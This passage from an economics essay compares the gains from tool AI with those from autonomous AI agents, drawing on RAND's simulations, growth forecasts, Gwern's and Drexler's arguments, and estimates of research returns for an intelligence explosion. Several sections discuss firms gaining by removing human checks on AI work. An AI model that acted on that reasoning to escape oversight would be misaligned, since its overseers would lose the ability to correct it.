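Advocates of tool AI often make three claims without distinguishing them. The first is that tools would produce most of the gain in GDP. The second is that tools would produce most of what people value, such as health, knowledge and safety, whether or not it counts toward GDP. The third is that tools would produce enough benefits that the remaining ones aren't worth the risk.

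Drexler comes closest to the claim about GDP. The reasoning in his chapter "AGI agents offer no compelling value" would apply to production as much as to research. Tegmark and Aguirre mostly argue that tools would deliver what people value. This argument appears in an interview in The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025), with curing cancer and eliminating traffic accidents as examples. Aguirre writes that without AGI "we may lose surprisingly little", and that millions of scientists with powerful tools can do what others expect from a million digital geniuses. But he concedes that cures for all diseases would take longer, which he calls a real cost.

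Bengio and colleagues claim only "many of the benefits" of AI, rather than most of them. Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers likewise explore the idea that advanced tools could supply many of the benefits people associate with AGI, in a scenario of a future with tool AI written for the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. They interviewed Aguirre and Korinek, among others, for it.

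### What specialised tools have achieved

Advocates most often cite AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. Biologists had spent decades determining roughly 200,000 protein structures by experiment, and a single structure often took months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million. Aguirre notes that training AlphaFold took about a hundred-thousandth of the computation used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

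AlphaFold's effect on research is harder to measure than its output. The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures to the public database. It also found that clinical articles were about twice as likely to cite research linked to AlphaFold as other work in structural biology. These findings suggest that the tool made scientists more productive and did not simply replace their experiments. They are weaker evidence of how much of the difference AlphaFold caused, because ambitious and well-funded laboratories may have adopted it sooner.

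A gain of this size in one field also has only a small effect on the whole economy. Even if the tasks that AlphaFold made nearly free had accounted for 5 percent of all research costs, total research effort would have risen by about 5 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, and technology would eventually be less than 2 percent higher. For tools to deliver most of the benefits, there would have to be many such programs. Protein structure was also an unusually suitable problem, with a clear test of success and a large public collection of correct answers to train on.

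The best evidence from medicine is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, whose full results Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to screening supported by AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the scans by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Radiologists decided whether to call each woman back.

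Screening detected 80.5 percent of cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it, without increasing false alarms. Interim results had shown that AI reduced the work of reading scans by 44 percent. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12 percent less common with AI, but that difference could have been due to chance, and the trial does not yet show how many lives earlier detection saved. The trial is still better evidence about tool AI than AlphaFold is, because random assignment rules out the possibility that better hospitals chose the better technology.

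The result also depends on how the work is divided between the tool and the expert, and even an accurate tool can add little to what the expert achieves. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes CheXpert, a system built to automate diagnosis from chest scans. When its diagnosis differed from a radiologist's, she could only accept its statistical best guess or keep to her own judgement. A system designed for collaboration might have led to a diagnosis that neither had reached alone.

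Tools under human direction are also limited because a person has to check their output. Tegmark's group at MIT works on AI that writes a program and a mathematical proof that the program does what its designer specified. According to Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), an AI-written summary of a talk Tegmark gave in Lisbon, the method now succeeds 96 percent of the time. Where the method applies, another program can check the proof, and people only need to write the specification. Few tasks outside software and mathematics have specifications this exact.

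### Estimates of growth from assistive AI

No growth estimate isolates tool AI as its advocates define it. The closest estimates use experiments in which people worked with early AI assistants. Acemoglu's low forecast comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), which multiplies four numbers. About 20 percent of US work, weighted by its value, consists of tasks that AI can affect. Businesses would find it profitable to use AI in 23 percent of these tasks within ten years. Where they use it, AI saves 27 percent of labour costs, and labour makes up a little over half of the tasks' total cost. The product is a rise in TFP of about 0.7 percent over ten years.

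Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula later in 2024, in *AI and Growth*, with a wider range of published values for each input. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, about ten times Acemoglu's, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points. They also estimate that AI would add 0.8 to 1.3 points a year if it raised productivity as much as electricity did in the 1920s or digital technology did around 2000.

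The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?*, also from 2024, assumes that AI makes workers about 30 percent more productive at the tasks it helps with, and that businesses adopt it about as quickly as they adopted earlier technologies. It accounts for the drag on growth from sectors that AI helps less, which take up a growing share of spending. It estimates that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth for ten years.

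*Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a compilation of published forecasts, includes two that are more optimistic. Goldman Sachs expects automation by AI to raise productivity by 15 percent over about ten years. Its forecast assumes that AI can do moderately difficult office tasks, that AI replaces workers when it can do at least half of their job, and that robots contribute nothing. In 2023 Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Korinek described a scenario in which AI raises productivity by 18 percent over ten years and permanently raises the growth rate by one percentage point.

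| Estimate | Extra productivity growth per year | Total gain after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 0.7 percent |
| OECD | 0.25 to 0.6 points | 2.5 to 6 percent |
| Aghion and Bunel, tasks (median) | 0.68 points | 7 percent |
| Aghion and Bunel, past technologies | 0.8 to 1.3 points | 8 to 14 percent |
| Goldman Sachs | about 1.4 points | 15 percent |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | about 2.7 points | about 30 percent |

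(The first three rows refer to TFP or similar measures, which exclude some of the effect of added capital, so they are somewhat low in comparison with the others.)

Most of these estimates probably understate what current tools can do. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of two early experiments, one on business writing and one on customer service, and both used AI from before 2024. His 23 percent comes from a study of computer vision, which often required a company to pay for its own system, whereas a general chatbot needs little adaptation. If businesses used AI in 40 percent of all work and halved the labour cost there, his formula would give a gain of about 11 percent instead of 0.7 percent. He also leaves out new scientific discoveries, which he did not expect to matter much within ten years.

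But better tools would not raise these estimates close to explosive growth. Suppose that within ten years AI doubled what every worker could do, including nurses and builders. Once investment had caught up, output would be double what it would otherwise have been, adding about 7 percentage points to annual growth during that decade. Growth would then fall back unless the tools kept improving. To sustain growth of 20 percent a year, tools would have to multiply every worker's productivity by about five every decade.

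Tools for researchers would add to this. In the earlier example, a tool that doubled what every researcher got done eventually raised output per person by 45 percent. If productivity in ordinary work also doubled, output per person would end up about 2.9 times as high as without AI. This is a rough upper estimate for assistive tools, and it is far more than any forecast in the table. But an economy growing by 18 percent a year would reach the same multiple in less than seven years.

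Whether tools deliver most of the GDP gain therefore depends on the alternative and the date of the comparison. If weak links hold back even general autonomous systems until the second half of the century, as in Jones and Tonetti's business-as-usual case, tools might deliver nearly all of the gain for decades. But if full automation comes soon and growth reaches double digits, the tools' share shrinks every year.

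### Benefits that GDP misses

GDP measures what people pay for goods and services, and leaves out much of what those goods and services are worth to them. In the Swedish trial, the hours that radiologists saved would appear in economic statistics in some form, but a woman's longer life would appear only through what she went on to earn and spend.

Economists can estimate such benefits from what people pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying, or from the extra wages they accept to take on slightly more risk. In *The Value of Health and Longevity* (2006), Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel estimated that a cure for cancer would be worth about $50 trillion to current and future Americans, several times US annual output at the time. Preventing all deaths on American roads would be worth around $500 billion a year, or 1.7 percent of GDP, since about 40,000 people die on them each year and the US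 Department of Transportation values a life saved at roughly $13 million. But GDP itself might hardly change, because people would spend less on hospitals and repairs.

GDP also misses much of the value people get from free and cheap products. Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated in 2025 that it was worth $97 billion a year to Americans beyond what they paid for it. That is only about 0.3 percent of GDP, but many times the revenue AI companies earned from them.

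These figures support the advocates' claim that tools could be worth much more than their effect on GDP, but they do not show that tools would provide most of the value. General autonomous systems might also cure cancer, and do it sooner. Cancer kills about 10 million people a year, so if these systems could find treatments five years earlier than scientists with tools, relying on tools could lead to tens of millions more deaths. Counting health therefore raises both the value of tools and the harm from forgoing autonomous systems. Which rises more depends on how much faster those systems would be.

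GDP also leaves out the value of avoiding a catastrophe, and of being able to earn a living and make one's own decisions. Aguirre appeals to all of these. He cites models by Korinek and others in which wages rise as AI takes over parts of jobs and collapse once it takes over whole jobs. He concludes that stopping before AGI gives us "the productivity without the vanished human wages". But in Korinek's model with Suh, the fastest growth comes only after machines have taken over all work, and Aguirre does not estimate how much of that growth society would give up by stopping earlier.

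### Whether tools would be enough

None of these advocates has published an estimate of the share of AI's gains that tools would capture. The 95 percent in Tegmark's Lisbon talk is the share of Americans who he says prefer controllable tools to superintelligence, not a share of the benefits. Aguirre quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought that models of the GPT-4 generation were "enough to power 20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth", but the quotation gives no growth rate. RAND, however, estimates that US output would be about 3.6 times as large by 2045 with agents as with tools, which is hard to reconcile with the claim about GDP.

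The claim that tools would be enough can hold even if that estimate is right, because it depends on weighing the lost gains against the risk. Aguirre argues that almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if society waits until it can build AGI safely, but that society could lose everything if it rushes and fails. *The Hopium Wars* likewise concludes that beneficial AGI would be worth waiting "another couple of decades" for.

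Delaying AGI would do more harm than this view suggests. About 60 million people die each year, so more than a billion people would die during a 20-year delay without receiving whatever AGI had to offer. Some of them would have died even with AGI, and tools would help others. But people who are old or ill now could miss all of AGI's benefits.

The argument is stronger for someone who cares about future generations. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine-learning researchers put the chance of a catastrophic outcome from superintelligence, including human extinction, above 10 percent. If waiting removed a 10 percent risk of losing the whole future, it would be worth giving up as much as a tenth of the future's value, and two decades are far less than a tenth of the time humanity might have left. This calculation doesn't depend on how much growth tools provide, but it holds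 only if the delay makes AGI safer. If the same risk remained after 20 years, society would have gone without AGI's added benefits for that time and only postponed the risk.

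## The view that autonomy carries most of the economic gain

If people have to start, direct and check everything AI does, the number of people limits how much work it can do. Autonomous agents remove this limit, because an economy can add agents as fast as it adds computing power. Some researchers conclude that most of the extra growth from AI comes from letting it act on its own, and that an economy using AI solely as a tool would get only a small part of that growth.

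### RAND's two worlds

Tobias Sytsma put numbers on this view in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a 2025 study for RAND. It simulates an advanced economy, modelled on that of the United States, from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, people do all the work of production:

Y = K^0.35 · (A · H)^0.65

H is the number of human workers. In Agent World, AI agents join them:

Y = K^0.35 · (A · (H + ω · N))^0.65

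N is the number of agents and ω (omega) is the number of people each agent can replace, which ranges from 1 to 10. Technology, A, multiplies only labour in these equations, so a one percent rise in A eventually raises output per person by one percent.

Research effort, R, also differs between the two worlds:

Tool World: R = (1 + a) · S

Agent World: R = S + b · M

S is the number of human researchers and M the number of AI researchers. The value of a is between 0.1 and 0.9, so tools multiply each human researcher's output by 1.1 to 1.9. Each AI researcher does the work of b people, where b is between 1 and 20. The number of human researchers grows by about 2.4 percent a year in both worlds. The multiplier from tools stays the same throughout a simulation, so tools raise the level of research output but not its growth rate, whereas the number of AI researchers can keep growing.

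In RAND's model, the number of agents depends on computing power. Society spends between 0.3 and 10 percent of GDP on computing power each year, and its price falls by 15 percent a year, so the same money buys about 26 times as much in 2045 as in 2025. From some date between 2026 and 2030, each unit of computing power also supports more agents as the price falls. RAND calls this self-replication, although in the equations it is only a fall in the cost of running an agent. With both effects, a dollar spent on computing power in 2045 supports roughly 36 to 660 times as many agents as a dollar spent in 2025. Agents also raise GDP, which increases spending on computing power and therefore the number of agents.

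Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, each time with values drawn at random from these ranges. The table's last column converts the median growth rates into output.

| | Mean growth per year | Median growth per year | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) | GDP in 2045 at median growth (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8 percent | 1.8 percent | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0 percent | 2.0 percent | 1.03 | 1.04 |
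| Agent World | 5.8 percent | 4.6 percent | 3.68 | 1.72 |

Tools add 3 percent to mean GDP and agents add 268 percent, so the gain from tools is about 1 percent of the gain from agents. At the median growth rates, it is 5 or 6 percent. The share is smaller on the mean figures because the economy grows extremely fast in a minority of simulations, which pulls up the mean. In some of them, GDP ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. RAND's best-known result, that the economy would be about 3.6 times as large with agents as with tools, is also a mean. At the median growth rates, it would be about 1.65 times as large.

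In 2 percent of the simulations, Tool World grows slightly faster than Agent World. RAND attributes this to agents that are inefficient and short of computing power. Another reason is that human researchers in Agent World get no benefit from tools in the research equations, so a few weak agents can add less than the tools they replace.

### How far the assumptions decide the result

Sytsma calls it unsurprising that Agent World grows faster, because his model defines Tool World as an economy limited by human population growth. Which world grows faster is therefore mostly an assumption. The size of the gap is more informative, but it depends on several modelling choices that favour agents and at least one that does not.

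The assumption that most reduces the estimated gain from tools is that they cannot make anyone outside research more productive. In Tool World, an accountant or a nurse with an AI assistant produces only as much as one without it, apart from the general benefit of better technology. Yet RAND bases its range for researchers on evidence that AI tools raise productivity by 14 to 60 percent in various occupations. If tools made all workers 30 percent more productive, output in Tool World would eventually be about 35 percent higher than without AI. That is half of the gain from agents at the median growth rates, or roughly a third if people in Agent World used the same tools. On the mean figures, the share would still be only about 13 percent.

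The reported 3 percent gain from research tools also seems low. Under the published equations, tools in the middle of the range would raise output by roughly 8 percent by 2045. The reported figure may be lower because the model's starting point already includes some AI assistance.

Agents, by contrast, are perfect substitutes for people, so an economy with enough of them has no weak links. Sytsma acknowledges that growth would be much slower if agents still needed people for part of the work, and that studies often find that current AI and people complement each other. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, even unlimited output in all cognitive work would raise GDP by only 50 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, before any workers moved to other tasks. Agents add more than that at RAND's median growth rate.

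Returns to research are also high in this model. With RAND's published exponent, one percent more research eventually raises output per person by about 1.8 percent, compared with about 0.5 percent at the returns of 0.32 used earlier. The higher returns make little difference to Tool World, where technology advances slowly. But once better technology has quadrupled output per person, sustaining the same rate of progress takes about twice as much research in RAND's model, and roughly 15 times as much at the lower returns.

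The simulations may also underestimate growth, because they assume that agents need far more computing power than a brain. RAND's benchmark is a brain that performs 10^15 operations per second. A machine running at that speed all day could do the work of about four people, since people work only part of the day. But in the simulations, an agent needs between 100 and 100,000 days of such a machine's time for each day of work, at least 400 times the benchmark. If agents came close to matching the brain's efficiency, Agent World would grow faster than most of the simulations show. The number of agents per unit of computing power affects the model's results most, followed by the share of GDP spent on computing power and the productivity of AI researchers. There is little evidence for the values assumed for any of the three.

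Sytsma also assumes that agents are safe, that companies can deploy them without social disruption, and that electricity does not run short. He presents the result as an upper bound on what agents could add, and separately estimates how large the benefits of safety would have to be to justify forgoing agents. The two worlds also differ in how general AI is, and Tool World excludes some of what advocates of tool AI want to keep. For example, it excludes driverless taxis, which Tegmark counts as tools, because they replace workers.

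Other models that treat AI as an additional workforce give the same ranking. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, simulated the Chinese and American economies and found that output grew much faster when AI produced goods independently than when human labour produced them. But autonomy alone does not sustain growth in one version of the model in *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025), which treats AI systems as a separate class of autonomous workers. Growth continues only if the amount of AI or of research keeps rising. A fixed number of agents would raise output to a higher level but not keep it growing, just as a fixed set of tools would.

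### The jump when agents do almost all research

RAND also reports that the largest gains appear only when agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers. Economies where agents make up less than a quarter of researchers grow only slightly faster than Tool World. Above 90 percent, growth is far faster by 2045, but the study gives three different minimums for the advantage: more than 15 percentage points in the introduction, 25 or more in the summary, and more than 30 in the detailed results. All three can be true, so the safest reading is at least 15 points. That figure is for growth in the final year, not the 20-year average, and applies only to the simulations that passed 90 percent.

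Sytsma's explanation is that ideas get harder to find, and only a very large number of agents can make up for this. In the economies above 90 percent, productivity growth falls until about 2040 and recovers after 2042, once there are enough agents.

Much of the jump follows from simple arithmetic. If the number of human researchers stays the same and each agent does as much as one person, total research effort depends on the agents' share like this:

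| Agents' share of researchers | Total research effort (people only = 1) |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.1 |
| 25 percent | 1.3 |
| 50 percent | 2 |
| 90 percent | 10 |
| 99 percent | 100 |
| 99.9 percent | 1,000 |

Raising the agents' share of research from 10 to 50 percent not quite doubles total research, while raising it from 50 to 90 percent multiplies the total by five. Above 90 percent, research has no upper limit, so that group includes economies with ten times as much research and others with a thousand times as much. The agents' share is also a result of cheap computing power rather than a choice made by each simulated society. Where agents are cheap enough to outnumber human researchers many times over, they are also cheap enough to do most of the work in production, which also speeds up growth.

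The finding therefore suggests that growth in this model depends on the total number of agents. It is only weak evidence that removing the last human researchers has a special benefit. A rule that one researcher in ten must be a person would still allow ten times as much research as people could do alone, or more if agents were more productive than people. But the number of agents could then grow only as fast as the number of human researchers, which would prevent the continuing expansion that causes the fastest growth.

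### Why autonomy raises output but assistance helps novices

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2025) separate autonomy from other capabilities more cleanly than RAND does. They compare an economy where AI agents can both carry out jobs and give advice with one where they can only advise people. AI has the same knowledge and computing power in both economies.

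In this model, every job involves a problem of random difficulty. A worker who knows enough to solve it produces one unit of output. If the worker gets stuck, they can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", but each request takes some of the solver's time, even if the solver doesn't know the answer. Firms therefore give routine jobs to less knowledgeable people and keep the most knowledgeable free for hard problems.

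Suppose that AI can solve 85 percent of problems and that each request for help takes half as long as a job. Suppose also, as the authors do, that there are more AI agents than people can use. A novice who cannot solve any problem alone asks the AI for help every time and completes 85 percent of her jobs. If AI can only advise, the spare agents have no other use, so competition drives the price of their advice to zero. The novice keeps everything she produces, an average of 0.85 units per job.

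If AI is autonomous, an agent that works alone also produces 0.85 units on average, so nobody will rent one out for less. The novice uses half of an agent's time for each job, so she pays 0.425 units per job. She completes as many jobs as before but keeps only half of what she produces.

For an expert who can solve every problem, autonomy has the opposite effect. She can assign routine jobs to agents and handle only the 15 percent of problems they fail to solve. Each agent takes up 7.5 percent of her time, so she can support about 13.3 agents. Together they produce 13.3 units, the agents cost 11.3 units to rent, and she keeps 2. If AI can only advise, she cannot assign it any jobs, and it competes with her to advise others.

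The model's equations give the following earnings if people's knowledge is spread evenly between these two extremes:

| Earnings, in units of output | Before AI | With AI that only advises | With autonomous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice who can solve no problems alone | 0.36 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Expert who can solve every problem | 1.58 | 1.24 | 2.00 |

Ide and Talamàs prove that this pattern holds generally. Once AI knows enough for people to use its advice, the least knowledgeable people's earnings are highest when AI can only advise, while people close to the top in knowledge earn more when it is autonomous. Experts gain from autonomous AI only while it cannot solve every problem. If it could, the most knowledgeable people would earn less than they did before AI.

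Total output is always higher with autonomy, because computing power that would otherwise be idle does useful work. An economy of one novice, one expert and 100 agents is an example. If AI can only advise, the novice produces 0.85 units, the expert produces 1 by working alone, and almost all the agents are idle. If AI is autonomous, the novice still produces 0.85, but the expert's team produces 13.3 and the other 86 agents produce about 73 by themselves. Total output rises from 1.85 to about 87 units, of which 85 go to the owners of the computing power.

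The size of this gap comes entirely from the assumption of 50 agents per person. With only a few agents, autonomy would add much less. Ide and Talamàs do not estimate the size of the gap in a real economy, and their model does not include growth. But it gives a reason to expect tools to fall further behind autonomous agents as computing power becomes more abundant, even if AI gains no new knowledge.

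Evidence from workplaces is consistent with both halves of the result. In one study of customer service, an AI assistant greatly helped less skilled workers and hardly affected experienced ones. But a study of job vacancies found that after the release of ChatGPT, American employers posted fewer openings for entry-level office jobs and more for executives, as one would expect if firms saw AI as a replacement for junior staff. The vacancy study did not vary AI's autonomy, so other changes in the economy may explain part of the pattern.

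The model also treats knowledge as a single scale, on which anyone who ranks higher can solve every problem those below can. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this assumption. If people and AI are good at different things, a firm can give people the problems that AI fails to solve, and they may succeed at those more often than at problems in general. People could then be useful even alongside an AI that solves more problems than they do.

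The expert's team also falls between RAND's two extremes, because agents do the jobs and a person handles the exceptions. If AI failed on only 1 percent of problems, the expert could support 200 agents instead of 13. Requiring a person to be in charge of every team would therefore reduce output less and less as AI improved. But she could support that many agents only if they recognised when they were stuck. If she had to check every finished job, and each check took half as long as a job, she could support only two agents, no matter how good they were.

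### Whether agents outcompete tools

Slow human checking is central to the best-known argument against tool AI. In the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the independent researcher Gwern argues that agents would outcompete tools even if many people preferred tools, because agents would be more useful and more intelligent.

The first half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that applies the weak-link argument to time. Suppose that AI spends nine hours on a report and a person spends one hour checking it. Skipping the check would save a tenth of the time. If AI becomes 100 times as fast, its part takes about five minutes, but the check still takes an hour. Skipping the check would then make the process about 12 times as fast. The better AI becomes, the more a company gains by removing the person.

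People may also start to make the results worse. Gwern's example is a form of chess in which human players could consult computers. At first, the players chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. Later they chose among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, human errors, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, decided more and more games.

The second half of the argument is that a tool learns from the data people give it, while an agent can look for the data it needs, test its ideas and learn from the results. AlphaGo reached a professional level by learning to predict the moves of human Go players, but it became better than any person only by playing against itself. Gwern adds that an agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool.

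This last point depends, as Gwern says, on the agent knowing when not to act. That condition is hard to meet where mistakes are expensive. The argument about learning has a mixed record. Language models acquired much of their ability by predicting existing text, without choosing their data or acting in the world. But their developers have since turned them into agents, as he expected. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, attributes this to customer demand and commercial sense.

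Gwern's argument is stronger as a prediction of what companies will build than as an estimate of what society would lose by forbidding it. One of his examples is high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares within fractions of a second. If a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay, a firm that removes the supervisor can trade twice as fast and take profits from its rivals, but the economy produces hardly anything more. In other industries, such as software or drug research, faster work would raise total output. Firms face competitive pressure to use agents in both cases, so the popularity of agents is a poor measure of how much they contribute to growth.

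The strongest reply accepts that AI should be able to act. In his report for the Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler argues that customers value particular services, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or caring for a patient, and that no single service needs every AI ability. Some of the specialised systems he describes would be agents that learn from experience and act without waiting for approval within one job. They would have most of the advantages that Gwern describes, because an agent can learn by acting without having abilities unrelated to its job. AlphaGo, for example, needed to play against itself, but the only task it had to learn was Go.

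Drexler also responds to the problem of slow checking by arguing that people can set goals and monitor results from outside the development process, without approving each step. Designers partly control how much independence a system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes five levels, defined by the user's role, and shows how a developer can move between them without changing the underlying model or its tools. A company could therefore let the same agent work alone on routine tasks but require approval for risky ones.

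Experience since 2019 supports part of this picture. In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark credits Drexler with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a collection of services rather than as one independent agent. However, today's services often run on a single general model, so a service can be specialised even when the system behind it has broad abilities.

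Drexler's reply is a good defence of forgoing general agents, but not of RAND's Tool World. In RAND's equations, specialised agents would produce the same growth as general ones if they covered the same jobs. Keeping people in charge of every task would still lose much of that growth if agents became cheap and numerous. Drexler also concedes that no clear line separates safe services from dangerous general agents, and he thinks somebody will probably build such agents unless others actively prevent it.

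## How fast research returns diminish and whether computing power limits them

The five positions disagree partly about numbers in equations they share. For automated research, the most important number is r, the returns to research, because research done entirely by machines keeps accelerating only if r is above one. Some published estimates of r for software are above one and others are below. Most of them also assume that research requires only thinking, although AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

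### How economists estimate r

The usual method compares how fast a technology improved with how fast research on it grew. In chips, performance doubled about five times for each doubling of investment, so r is about 5. If technology improves at a steady pace, the same comparison works with growth rates:

r = g_A / g_R

This ratio is lower than the true r if progress was speeding up during the period, and higher if progress was slowing down.

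Both growth rates are hard to measure for AI. Nobody observes the quality of AI software directly, so researchers estimate how much AI systems have improved, subtract what larger training runs alone would have achieved, and attribute the rest to software. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains that range from 1.5-fold, for the main stage of training small models, to tenfold, for the whole process of building a model. They use a threefold gain in their own calculation and assume that research effort has also tripled each year, which gives an r of 1. With the same growth in research effort, r would be about 0.4 for a 1.5-fold gain and about 2.1 for a tenfold gain.

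Research effort includes staff, computing power for experiments and, increasingly, computing power that runs AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues weight the growth of each by its share of spending, but companies do not publish those shares. The staff figures also include people who do no research. Work by AI may no longer be a small part of research effort, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

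Several teams have estimated r for particular kinds of software. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho studied chess programs in 2024. In 2025, Ho and Parker Whitfill studied computer vision and language models, and Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden studied computer vision. Karthik Tadepalli collects these results in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and adds his own estimate, based mainly on how quickly language models have become cheaper to run. The table compares these estimates with Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole economy and for chips.

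| Estimate | Technology | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom and colleagues | Whole US economy | about 0.3 | |
| Bloom and colleagues | Computer chips | about 5 | |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
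| Tadepalli | Running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

All the software estimates are well above the figure for the whole economy, so the general tendency of ideas to get harder to find does not rule out an explosion in software. Among them, only Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models has a range entirely above one. It concerns the technology that AI companies are trying to improve, but Tadepalli's estimate for the same technology is barely above one.

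### Just below and just above one

A small difference in r changes the long-run outcome but may not change the next few years much. For example, if AI does all software research on a fixed number of chips, with no duplicated work, each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers. But because ideas get harder to find, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. If r is one, the two effects cancel out and each doubling takes the same time.

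In the table below, the first doubling takes three months. At a threefold gain per year, a doubling would take about seven and a half months, so the example assumes that automation immediately makes progress about two and a half times as fast.

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Months to a thousandfold improvement | Months until the equation gives infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
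| 0.83 | 15 percent longer | 62 | never |
| 0.93 | 5 percent longer | 38 | never |
| 1 | the same | 30 | never |
| 1.07 | 4 percent shorter | 25 | 68 |
| 1.26 | 13 percent shorter | 17 | 23 |
| 1.89 | 28 percent shorter | 10 | 11 |

A thousandfold improvement would take a little over six years at a threefold gain a year. Automated researchers would achieve it in just over three years with r at 0.93, and in about two with r at 1.07. Only the second case is an explosion in the mathematical sense, but both would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. The initial increase in speed therefore matters a great deal when r is close to one. It would matter much less with r at 0.32, as in the economy as a whole, because each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last, and the third would take almost five years.

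### Experiments and computing power

These calculations assume that adding artificial researchers is enough to produce more research. But researchers have to train models to find out which ideas work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and 10 percent for the final training of its models. If thinking cannot replace experiments, a fixed number of chips will limit progress even with an enormous number of artificial researchers.

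Erdil and Barnett make this objection in their Epoch AI essay. They note that, of the kinds of software they compare, AI has had the fastest progress and the fastest growth in computing power for experiments, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but they acknowledge that it does not show whether more thinking could replace experiments. They therefore borrow an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 from a study of labour and capital in US manufacturing. They argue that, at that elasticity, a software-only acceleration would end before software became ten times as efficient.

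If a company spends half of its research budget on experiments, ten times as many artificial researchers would raise its total research effort only 2.4-fold, and unlimited researchers would raise it about fivefold. With r at one, software that is ten times as efficient needs ten times as much research to keep improving at the same rate. With only 2.4 times as much, progress would slow by about three quarters.

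An elasticity of one would remove the ceiling on research effort, but an explosion would still require r to exceed 2, because one percent more labour would raise research effort by only half a percent. None of the central estimates for software in the table is that high. Erdil and Barnett consider a software-only explosion unlikely, though they admit that their evidence is weak and that the elasticity in AI research could be one or more.

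The most direct attempt to measure this elasticity produced two opposite results. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to wages. If companies can easily replace thinking with computing power, they should have bought far more of it per employee, and they did. This result implies an estimated elasticity of 2.58, which means that a shortage of chips would not prevent an intelligence explosion if r were above one.

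But the size of a useful experiment may depend on the size of the best models. These models grew so quickly that an experiment at that scale became more expensive relative to wages, even as each calculation became cheaper. Companies still devoted a growing share of their spending to computing power, which is consistent with having no good substitute for large experiments. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments of this size instead of raw computing power, they estimate an elasticity of −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

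The two estimates conflict because one attributes purchases of computing power to cheap chips, while the other attributes the same purchases to expensive experiments. If the elasticity is below one, an explosion with a fixed number of chips would require new ideas to get easier to find as software improved. In that case, a constant number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

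There is some statistical reason to prefer the pessimistic estimate. If only raw computing power mattered, accounting for model size should not change the result, but it changes the result completely. But the pessimistic estimate depends more on weak data. The study has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and it assumes that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio comes from a report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies a ratio of nine to one for the same company and year, although it may define experiments differently. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the result if the true ratio had been constant, but if the true ratio changed over time, the estimate could be badly wrong.

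In response to the objection, Forethought argued that better algorithms reduce the computing power that experiments need. This helps if researchers can keep running experiments of a fixed quality, but not if each experiment has to be nearly as large as the latest training run, because better algorithms do not change how many runs of that size a company's chips can perform. AI could still avoid this limit by learning to predict the behaviour of large models from much smaller experiments.

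Computing power may also limit how useful new algorithms are. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older model designs with and without later improvements to measure what each improvement contributed. Tadepalli reports that their estimates account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefits depend on the size of the training run. The remaining changes, which help at any size, improved efficiency about 2.6-fold. If computing power stopped growing, much of the software progress in the usual estimates might stop too. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation. They suggest that researchers looked for improvements that work at large scale because their companies were building larger models. With a fixed number of chips, researchers might have found different improvements.

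### How many researchers can work at once

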